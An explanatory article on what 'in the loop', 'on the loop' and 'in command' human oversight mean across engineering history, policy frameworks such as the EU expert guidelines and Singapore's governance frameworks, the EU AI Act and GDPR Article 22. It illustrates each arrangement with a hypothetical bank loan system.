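# What in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command oversight requirements demand in practice

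## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" mean?

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises it and has the authority to change what it does. Laws on artificial intelligence, military directives and the safety rules of several industries require such oversight, and three phrases commonly describe how a person might provide it. A person "in the loop" usually has to contribute to an output, or approve it, before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts without waiting for approval, and can intervene. A person "in command" decides whether, when and how the system is used, without taking part in each decision.

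Authors often depart from these usual meanings, and this matters in practice. A bank ordered to keep a person in the loop has to know whether that person must approve every loan or only be able to stop one. Approving every loan takes enough staff to read every application, while being able to stop one might take only a single employee with a stop button. Influential definitions support both readings.

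### The loop and its edges

An automated system that acts on the world takes in information (sense), works out what it implies (assess), chooses an action (decide) and carries it out (act). Engineers call this a loop because the action changes the situation, and the system then takes in the new information and starts again. A thermostat does this with a temperature reading, and a bank's loan system does it with application forms and credit histories.

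People can enter at any of these steps, and a rule that only requires a person in the loop doesn't specify which. If a loan officer makes the final choice after seeing only a risk score, the officer decides, but the machine does all the sensing and assessing. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens similarly divided automation into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it, as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

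"The loop" can also mean a single decision, a mission made up of many decisions, or the system's whole life from the first plan to its retirement. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, illustrates the problem with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but nobody is if it means the guidance to the target. The card advises specifying the loop before making any claim about who is in it.

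On its widest reading, "in the loop" excludes nothing. Anderson and Fort, in *Human Where?* (2022), report an objection of this kind that Hammes made in 2020 about weapons supposedly able to operate without human input. Hammes argued that people still design, build, position and program such weapons, so there is always some human input.

### From fire control to supervision

Anderson and Fort traced the vocabulary to military control engineering. The phrase now suggests human authority over a machine, but it first referred to the human as a component of one. The earliest distinct use they found in print is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report, and they think engineers were probably saying it by the 1940s. Engineers at the time were trying to make missile fire control precise and stable, and the human operator was part of the control circuit. Operators were hard to model because people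 adapt to their equipment, so no fixed equation describes their behaviour. In 1954, Birmingham and Taylor advised designers to make the operator's task, where practicable, no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. Engineers also wrote about people who monitored a machine for safety, but Birmingham and Taylor treated that as a separate job.

The idea of the overseer owes more to research on supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, a computer carries out the detailed steps through its own sensors and motors, and the person watches, adjusts occasionally and takes over when something goes wrong. Undersea work was an early case, because murky water and delayed signals made it hard to steer a remote arm by hand from the surface. Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), reviewed how people control such machines at different degrees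 of automation. Their ten levels of automation became the standard scale. The table lists the levels in the order of the 2000 version, which Shneiderman reprints, and shows what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
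| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already happened |
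| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action has already happened |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the overseer does not respond. Level 5 is an approval gate, where nothing happens until a person says yes. Level 6 is a veto window, a period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. The computer's proposal and most of the screen may be identical in both cases. If the overseer is busy, absent or unsure, work piles up at an approval gate and somebody complains. With a veto window, the actions go ahead, and the lack of review may go unnoticed unless someone counts the actions that no person looked at. Level 6 also does not specify the length of the window, so a week and half a second both qualify.

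Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Shneiderman objects that the scale puts human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, as if more of one must mean less of the other. He prefers to treat them as separate quantities. A modern camera, for example, automates a great deal and still leaves the photographer in control of the picture. Airbags and pacemakers have to act faster than anyone could intervene, so for these he would rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

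The scale also has no level that corresponds to being in command, because every level describes a single decision. A manager who can withdraw a level 10 system from service has a power over it that the scale does not cover.

### Weapons, then policy

"On the loop" came later than "in the loop". The earliest use Anderson and Fort found was in a 2000 paper on touch devices, where it had nothing to do with monitoring. By 2011, they found it in work on planning drone missions, where the person monitors the plan's progress. The debate over autonomous weapons then brought the phrases into public use. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, sorts robotic weapons into three groups. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them,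 and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input. The US Defense Department used different terms for some of the same distinctions, and Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its own "on the loop" to the department's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervised so little that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. One of its examples of doubtful supervision is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It quotes Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who said the operator has only a veto and half a second to use it. That arrangement is level 6 on paper, but Singer noted that few operators would challenge the machine's judgement.

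The definitions that European policy documents most often cite came seven years later. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up to advise it, presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines name three approaches through which an organisation can achieve oversight, and Pratesi and Siebert, in *Human Agency and Oversight*, reproduce the definitions:

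- Human-in-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system".
- Human-on-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with monitoring of the system's operation.
- Human-in-command is "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, together with the ability to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. That can include deciding not to use the system, setting levels of human discretion, or making sure that someone can override a decision.

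The first definition requires that a person be able to intervene in every decision cycle, but not that they actually intervene or approve anything. Even so, the Expert Group adds that this capability is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", so its guidelines cannot support a general demand for a human in every decision. The guidelines tie the degree of oversight to the system's application and risk. Other things being equal, they require more testing and stricter governance the less oversight a person can exercise.

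The second definition is also unusual in placing the person partly in the design phase, before the system has made any decision, whereas Human Rights Watch's operator is present while the weapon is working. Anderson and Fort trace the use of "in command" for AI to these guidelines, though they found online uses from 2017 in connection with the group's work. They object that the term is general enough to cover almost any relation between people and AI.

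Later writers have mostly kept the phrases and returned to the stricter sense of "in the loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "in the loop" means approving each decision, "on the loop" means monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" means setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), use "in the loop" only where the system produces no output without the person's contribution. Older senses also survive. By the early 1990s, machine learning researchers were using the phrase for people who train an algorithm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how that sense has merged with those from aviation, where the human must prevent harm, and weapons, where the human must authorise the consequential act. One employee may now have all three jobs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price,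 in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), urge lawmakers to decide which role they want a person to play before putting one in the loop.

### One loan system, three arrangements

A hypothetical bank receives 300 personal loan applications a day. Its system reads each application and the applicant's credit history, estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay, and produces a decision to grant or refuse the loan. One morning, its decision is to refuse a loan to a self-employed plumber whose income varies from month to month.

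In the ordinary sense, having a person in the loop means the bank has an approval gate. The proposed refusal goes to a loan officer, who opens the file, sees three years of steady annual earnings and grants the loan instead. The bank sends no letter and pays out no money until she has confirmed or changed the proposal. If she is ill and nobody covers for her, the plumber has to wait for a decision.

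With a person on the loop, the bank has a limited time to veto the system's decision. The system refuses the plumber and puts the letter in a queue for an hour. A supervisor watches a list of the day's decisions, with the unusual ones at the top, and can stop any letter. The plumber's refusal goes out unless she notices the case and stops it within the hour, even if she is in a meeting at the time.

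When people are only in command, nobody at the bank looks at the plumber's file before he gets his answer. In January, a lending committee decided to use the system for loans under €10,000 but not for mortgages, and set the risk limit at which the system refuses an applicant. The committee reviews refusal rates and complaints every month. If it notices in February that the system turns away many self-employed people, it can change the risk limit or withdraw the system, but this helps the plumber only if the bank reopens his case.

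A bank can combine these arrangements, with a committee setting limits, a supervisor watching the small loans and officers approving the large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering oversight in this way, according to what is at stake. Under the Expert Group's wording, the same staff would have different labels. The supervisor with the one-hour queue would be in the loop because she can intervene in every decision, even though she never approves a loan.

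Any of these people can be present and still have no effect on the decisions. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, the officer might see the plumber's steady earnings and still refuse him because the system recommended it. Another is opacity, which means that an overseer cannot find out why a system produced an output. The officer's file might contain a risk score but no reasons, so she cannot tell a sound refusal from one caused by a data error.

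Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without making a judgement that could have led to a different decision. An officer who gives each of the day's 300 applications one minute spends five hours confirming outputs, and may soon be doing so with little thought. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate that people rubber-stamp provides no oversight. The bank's records would still show a human approval on every loan.

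## Do policy documents agree on what each label requires?

Policy documents mostly agree that a person "in the loop" must do something before a decision takes effect. They agree less about "on the loop", and they contradict one another about "in command", which can mean a board's authority over a whole system or a clerk's approval of a single case. Most of these documents are opinions, checklists and voluntary frameworks, so they aren't legally binding. But a bank that adopted one as its internal rule would have very different work to do depending on which one it chose.

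### Control "at all times"

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body representing employers, workers and civil society groups, called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI in an opinion adopted on 31 May 2017. This was two years before the Expert Group's guidelines, to which Anderson and Fort trace the phrase. The EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, as saying that people should "retain control over these machines at all times". EESC (2019) repeated the formula in a position paper.

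Taken literally, control at all times means somebody can stop or redirect a system at any moment, which is stricter than the Expert Group's definition. But Muller also explained the phrase as deciding if, when and how people use AI in daily life, including whether they want machines to make medical decisions, which society could settle years before anyone builds the machine. The full opinion, in the *Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union* (2017), the German edition of the EU's official journal, applies the phrase to the workplace, where employees should help develop the systems they work with so that they keep enough autonomy and control. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller also said that humans should take high-risk decisions themselves, and that a machine could take others only if a human "in command" can explain its reasons.

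European Interest reports that the EESC also applies the principle to driverless vehicles. For a carmaker, this could mean a remote operator who can stop any car at any moment, a public decision on whether to allow such cars, or an engineer who can explain afterwards why one braked. The opinion does not specify which. The committee asks for rules on which decisions machines may take and when human intervention should be compulsory, so it evidently did not expect a person to be involved in every decision.

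### A checklist and a standard

The Expert Group turned its guidelines into questions that organisations answer about their own systems. It presented the final version, the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*, in July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders. Organisations can use the parts they find relevant and add others, according to the OECD's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The results are based on the organisation's own answers and serve only to identify areas for improvement (Insight Centre, *How to complete ALTAI*). A bank that describes its loan officers as "in the loop" but gives them no time to read the files has therefore completed the list badly, but it has not breached ALTAI.

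The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on controllability, TS 8200, in 2024. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state, how control passes to the controller, and how much time and other resources the transfer takes. The controller can be a person or another external agent, so a system could count as controllable with no human watching it. Controllability is easier to test than any of the three labels because an engineer can time a transfer of control. The two bodies have also worked on separate guidance for human oversight, numbered 42105.

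### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) and its media and technology regulator (IMDA) issued the second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in 2020. It remains in place as voluntary guidance for AI that makes predictions from past data, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Its definitions are unusually clear:

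- In the loop, the system only recommends, and no decision goes ahead without an affirmative human act.
- Over the loop, a person monitors the system, can adjust it while it runs and can take over when something unexpected happens.
- Out of the loop, nobody can override the system as it carries out its decisions.

PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, but others separate them. In *Principles into Practice*, a UK resource on military AI, a person over the loop has strategic oversight but may be less able to intervene than a person on the loop.

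An organisation chooses an arrangement by estimating how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. An online shop that recommends food can leave people out of the loop, because a bad suggestion does little damage and customers still decide what to buy. PDPC does not specify which arrangement suits each combination of likelihood and severity, and organisations must decide for themselves what counts as harm. They may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. PDPC notes that a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. Both can do enough harm to justify requiring human approval, but they operate too fast for it. PDPC advises that safety-critical systems let a person take control, or shut down safely where human control is impossible.

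The framework's examples do not always fit its labels. The ride-hailing company Grab describes its trip allocation system as out of the loop because it makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute, too many for anyone to review, and a poor match rarely hurts anyone. Yet Grab continuously reviews the model's performance, which the Expert Group would count as part of being on the loop. PDPC's example of a human over the loop is a driver using satellite navigation, but the driver picks from several routes the device offers, which looks more like being in the loop.

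Singapore now has a separate voluntary framework for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as databases and payment systems. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May 2026, with an update in June. It describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps such as deleting a database, or only observe. At the last level, the organisation may audit the agent's actions afterwards, when it is too late to stop them.

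IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it focuses on when to require approval. It suggests approval gates before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own gates. Tencent's coding assistant, for example, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. If the approver is unavailable, IMDA advises denying the action by default.

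IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that approvers are rubber-stamping, though a very reliable agent would produce one too.

### Where the texts contradict each other

Some writers rank the labels by degree of human involvement, which changes what "in command" means. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a 2023 white paper by Simone Kopeinik and colleagues for the Swiss inspection company SGS, ranks "in command" highest, with a person actively involved in every decision. One of its examples is a calculator, whose user triggers each operation. A hospital director who can withdraw a diagnostic system but never looks at a scan would meet the Expert Group's definition but not this one. However, the white paper also defines "in command" as supervising a system's operation and deployment,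 which the director does.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match each label to a level of risk. They assign "on the loop" to low and medium risks, "in the loop" to medium and medium-high risks, and "in command" to the highest risks. They rate a bank's loan system as high risk, so a loan officer or risk manager has to be in command, which here means reviewing the system's recommendations and approving or overriding them. Most other documents would call that being in the loop, and elsewhere in the paper Kandikatla and Radeljić also write that credit approvals typically need a human in the loop. Muller, by contrast, wanted a human in command where the machine makes the decision.

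Kopeinik and colleagues likewise advise against using only on-the-loop oversight for high-risk systems, unless automation would be safer than human intervention. That exception is broad. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation or strict human authority even when an autonomous vehicle is avoiding a collision, where waiting for a person could cause the crash.

The table compares the main definitions. None of these documents sets a penalty, so the last column shows what would fall short of each definition.

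| Source and label | Who acts | When | With what power | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EESC, in command | "People" | At all times | Control machines and decide whether to use them | Losing control, with no test for it |
| European Commission, ALTAI | The organisation | When it assesses itself | Identify improvements | Nothing |
| PDPC, in the loop | The person deciding | Before each decision takes effect | Approve or refuse | A decision without a human act |
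| PDPC, over the loop | A supervisor | While the system runs | Adjust it or take over | No means of taking over |
| IMDA, approval checkpoint | A trained approver | Before sensitive or unusual actions | Approve, reject or edit | An action that skips the checkpoint |
| Kopeinik and colleagues, in command | The user | At every decision | Start each operation | A decision without the user |
| Kandikatla and Radeljić, in command | A loan officer or risk manager, for example | Before a high-risk decision | Approve, override or pause use | A decision nobody reviewed |

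### Keep the terms or drop them?

Anderson and Fort think the terms are at fault. Their survey lists ten meanings of "in the loop", four of "on the loop" and eight of "out of the loop". They found that writers rarely argued about what a term meant and instead made up new ones for new contexts. More fundamentally, they object that the Expert Group's definitions drop the older engineering sense without settling whether a person can be both a component and an overseer. They would instead rate how far people take part in the communities that produce a technology. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also wants to drop the labels, at least at the US Defense Department, and ask how and to what extent people keep control over a process.

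In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux keep the terms but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if they are a necessary cause of the decision. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but they can step in to prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop, even if signing has become routine. A supervisor who watches and lets every decision pass is on the loop, and her choice not to intervene still has some value if she would have stopped a bad decision.

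They divide "on the loop" into three forms, which the loan system can illustrate:

- **Synchronous:** the supervisor can stop a refusal before the letter goes out. Elapsed time does not matter, so a day's delay would still qualify if the decision had not yet taken effect.
- **Asynchronous:** the lending committee reviews past refusals and changes how the system treats later applicants.
- **Anticipatory:** the committee sets the risk limit in advance and can revise it in light of how the system behaves. If nobody could revise the limit, Baum and Laux would count it as ordinary design.

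One car can involve several of these roles. In their example, the car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks a route around traffic by itself but lets the driver override the choice, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand still has anticipatory control.

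Baum and Laux also ask whether the person's judgement is independent of the system. A judge can weigh a risk score against her own reading of the case. An intensive-care clinician who has long worked with a warning system may have learned to judge danger by the system's criteria, even when he overrides it. That would make him a weaker check on the system, though he could still intervene.

### Does oversight belong on the loop?

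Baum and Laux claim that oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* defines an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system consciously and to intervene when necessary to reduce its risks substantially. Someone whose approval the process needs in order to run is, in that role, part of what the overseer should monitor. On this view, the effective oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems means having a person on the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve that arrangement for lower risks.

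A careful mandatory sign-off is a hard case for this claim. Suppose a loan officer must sign every refusal. She has the training, the time and the full file, can block any refusal, and catches most of the wrong ones. She meets every condition in the definition of an overseer, and none of them concerns whether the process could run without her. Baum and Laux would reply that she has two roles, one when she signs and another when she scrutinises. But by their own definition, she cannot be on the loop if the process cannot finish without her.

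Their reply works only if the bank has two processes. The system produces proposals without her, so she is on the loop of that process, while the bank's final decision needs her signature. Baum and Laux accept that the labels depend on where one draws a process's boundary. But then any careful gatekeeper is on the loop of some process, so the claim doesn't help a bank decide whether to build a gate or a switch.

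The claim follows from their premise that oversight is external to the decision, so it is a choice about how to use the word "oversight". They do not compare how many errors people catch under each arrangement. They argue that a well-run switch may protect people better than a careless gate. That is plausible, but a careful gate would also protect people better than a switch nobody watches.

Baum and Laux are more convincing in their practical warning that a person whose job is to keep the process moving may be reluctant to stop it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

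### Is "in command" a third tier?

In the Expert Group's sense, "in command" mostly concerns the use of the system rather than its individual outputs, so it can accompany any other oversight arrangement. The ladders present it as a separate tier that an organisation could choose instead of the other two, but they describe a person who takes part in every decision, which "in the loop" already covers. PDPC does not list "in command" as a type of oversight, but its examples include people who fill this role. At Mastercard, a Governance Council reviews AI projects that score as high risk and decides whether to approve them. Such a council could approve a system with an approval gate, a veto window or neither.

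It therefore makes more sense to treat being in command as a duty that applies whether people are in the loop or on it. Much of that duty resembles the asynchronous and anticipatory forms in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, because the people in command review results and reset limits. The decision not to adopt a system falls outside that taxonomy, which covers only systems in operation. Under the requirement that limits be open to revision, a board that approves a system once, receives no reports and cannot reconsider has made a design choice and is no longer in command.

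The duty can fall on staff as well as boards. The Expert Group's definition includes deciding how to use a system in a particular situation, as a doctor does when she sets aside a diagnostic tool for one patient. A rule that requires people to be in command should therefore specify which powers belong to the institution and which belong to the staff who use the system. If the rule accepts "in command" as a substitute for the other arrangements, the bank can send the self-employed plumber a refusal that nobody was able to stop. If "in command" is an additional duty, the lending committee must also decide whether refusals like his need a person's approval or a period in which someone can veto them, and be accountable for that choice.

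## What do laws on AI and automated decisions require of the human?

Two EU laws set different requirements for the human role in a bank's automated loan system. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires that people be able to oversee certain systems effectively. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions about people in which no human plays a real part. A loan officer can meet the AI Act's oversight requirement while the decisions she oversees still count as automated under the GDPR. The UK and California have rules similar to the GDPR's, each with its own test for whether a human played a real part.

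### Which systems need an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its intended use, or if it is part of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. Annex III includes evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, so the bank's system is high-risk. The plumber's self-employment doesn't change this, because his loan is personal. But according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that scored his business using only business data would fall outside this category.

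Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, a bank cannot take its system off the high-risk list by putting an officer in charge of every decision. Classification depends on what the system is for. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt them.

Human involvement can matter indirectly, by helping to show that a listed system's task is limited enough for an exemption. A provider may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. A tool that only checks whether a loan form is complete might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, so it excludes credit scoring. A provider cannot avoid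 this by splitting a scoring system into harmless-looking modules, because the guidelines require the combination to be assessed as a whole, including linked AI agents.

The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Some systems are outside Article 14. The Act excludes those used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft because they have their own EU safety laws. For some other products, such as medical devices, a 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where the product's own rules protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those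 limits apply.

### What the provider must build in

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is the body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. Human involvement therefore cannot end at launch. It would not be enough for a lending committee to set a risk limit in January and never look at the system again.

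The article does not define "effectively", but under its second paragraph the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions tell officers to read each file, and the provider knows they will get 300 files a day, rubber-stamping is arguably a misuse the provider should have designed for. No court has yet had to decide this.

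The third paragraph requires measures in proportion to the system's risk, its autonomy and the context. They can be of either or both of two kinds:

- **Built into the system**, where this is technically feasible. The loan system might hold every refusal in a queue for an hour, or refuse to send a letter until an officer has opened the file.
- **Left to the deployer**, the organisation that uses the system. The provider identifies these measures before the sale, such as having a second officer check refusals of applicants with irregular incomes.

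Recital 73, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the article, adds that some systems should have built-in operating limits that the system cannot override. Of all the parts of the scheme, these limits depend least on the overseer's attention, because they hold whether or not anyone is watching. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces the passage.

### The five abilities

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the bank, the five abilities might look like this:

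- **Understand and monitor.** The officer knows what the system can and cannot do, and can spot anomalies. She might know that it was developed mainly on salaried applicants, and notice when refusals of self-employed people jump.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** She keeps the tendency in mind, especially when the system recommends a decision that she has to take.
- **Interpret the output.** She knows whether a score of 40 means a 40% chance of default or a rank among applicants, using whatever interpretation tools are available.
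- **Decide against the system.** She can choose not to use it in a particular case, or can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Intervene or stop.** She can interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. At the bank, a safe state might mean that no letters go out and no application disappears.

Article 14 requires that the overseer have these abilities, but it does not require her to use them at any particular rate. If an officer could override the system but never does, neither she nor the provider has broken the article. The provision on automation bias is weaker still, because it requires the provider to help her remain aware of the tendency but does not require that she resist it. A warning on the screen would contribute to awareness even if it had no effect on her decisions.

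The article never uses "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". Most of the abilities it lists suit a person on the loop. An approval gate would also let the officer override a refusal, and the power to reverse an output implies that some corrections can come after the decision. Deciding not to use the system in a particular case is part of what the Expert Group called being in command. The Act thus avoids the disputes over the labels, but it does not specify whether a bank officer must approve each loan.

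### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act does require approval for one use, remote biometric identification. This means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An example is a camera system that matches faces in a railway station against a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

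Two people must therefore approve each identification before the deployer acts on it. Separate verification matters because a colleague who sees the first reviewer's answer may just agree with it. Recital 73 makes compliance fairly easy to prove, however. Under it, the two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries of the two verifications could be sufficient.

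The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

When police use the technology on recorded material, they also may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If they use it to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. A single officer could comply with the ban on relying solely on the output, but the Act does not specify how much else that officer must consider.

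### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A trainee who cannot read a credit file lacks competence, and an officer who has to ask a manager before granting a loan the system refused lacks authority. Support is the least precise of these terms. It could cover time, staff and access to the file, but the article sets no limit on the number of cases per officer.

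The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use. It can organise its staff as it likes, but they must carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The choice between an approval gate and a veto window can therefore lie with the provider. If the instructions require an officer to confirm each refusal, the bank cannot replace the officer with a supervisor who watches a queue. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it must write the instructions and follow them.

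Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where they control them, and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If they have reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under the European Commission's text, banks meet the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign competent people.

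Larger companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### From when, and by what standard?

None of this binds the bank yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates are fixed, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although the Commission had wanted to link the start to the readiness of standards and guidance.

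Systems already on the market at the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, a date datalawgy also gives in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A bank that installs its loan system in 2027 could therefore go years without having to comply with Article 14, provided the system's design does not change significantly.

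Providers will look to a harmonised standard for the detail that Article 14 leaves out. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, had already issued an interim guide, *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which will be revised as the standards develop.

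The draft standard's headings address the practical difficulties of oversight much more directly than Article 14 does. DIN lists clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on overload. The draft has separate clauses for continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review, so the drafters evidently regard reviewing past outputs as a form of oversight. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that the Act mentions. For biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of reviewers and technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed matches.

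Testing will be hard even with a standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can press a stop button to check that it stops the system, but must also test the officer to find out whether they would press it at the right moment.

### When is a decision no longer automated?

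Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan is a standard example. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a business relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

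If a human takes a real part in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. This gives businesses a reason to add a person to the process, or at least to appear to. Under the AI Act, having such a person is an obligation that comes with the system. Baum and Laux distinguish the two roles by treating the human in Article 22 as part of the decision and the human in Article 14 as a check on it.

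In 2018, European data protection authorities used joint guidelines to try to close the loophole. They wrote that a business cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. If the bank's officer routinely applies the system's refusals without influencing the result, the refusals are still solely automated.

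The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. If so, Article 22 would not have covered the score, because SCHUFA made no decision. It might not have covered the refusal either, because a person at the lender could have been involved.

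The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender often could not explain a score it had only bought. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

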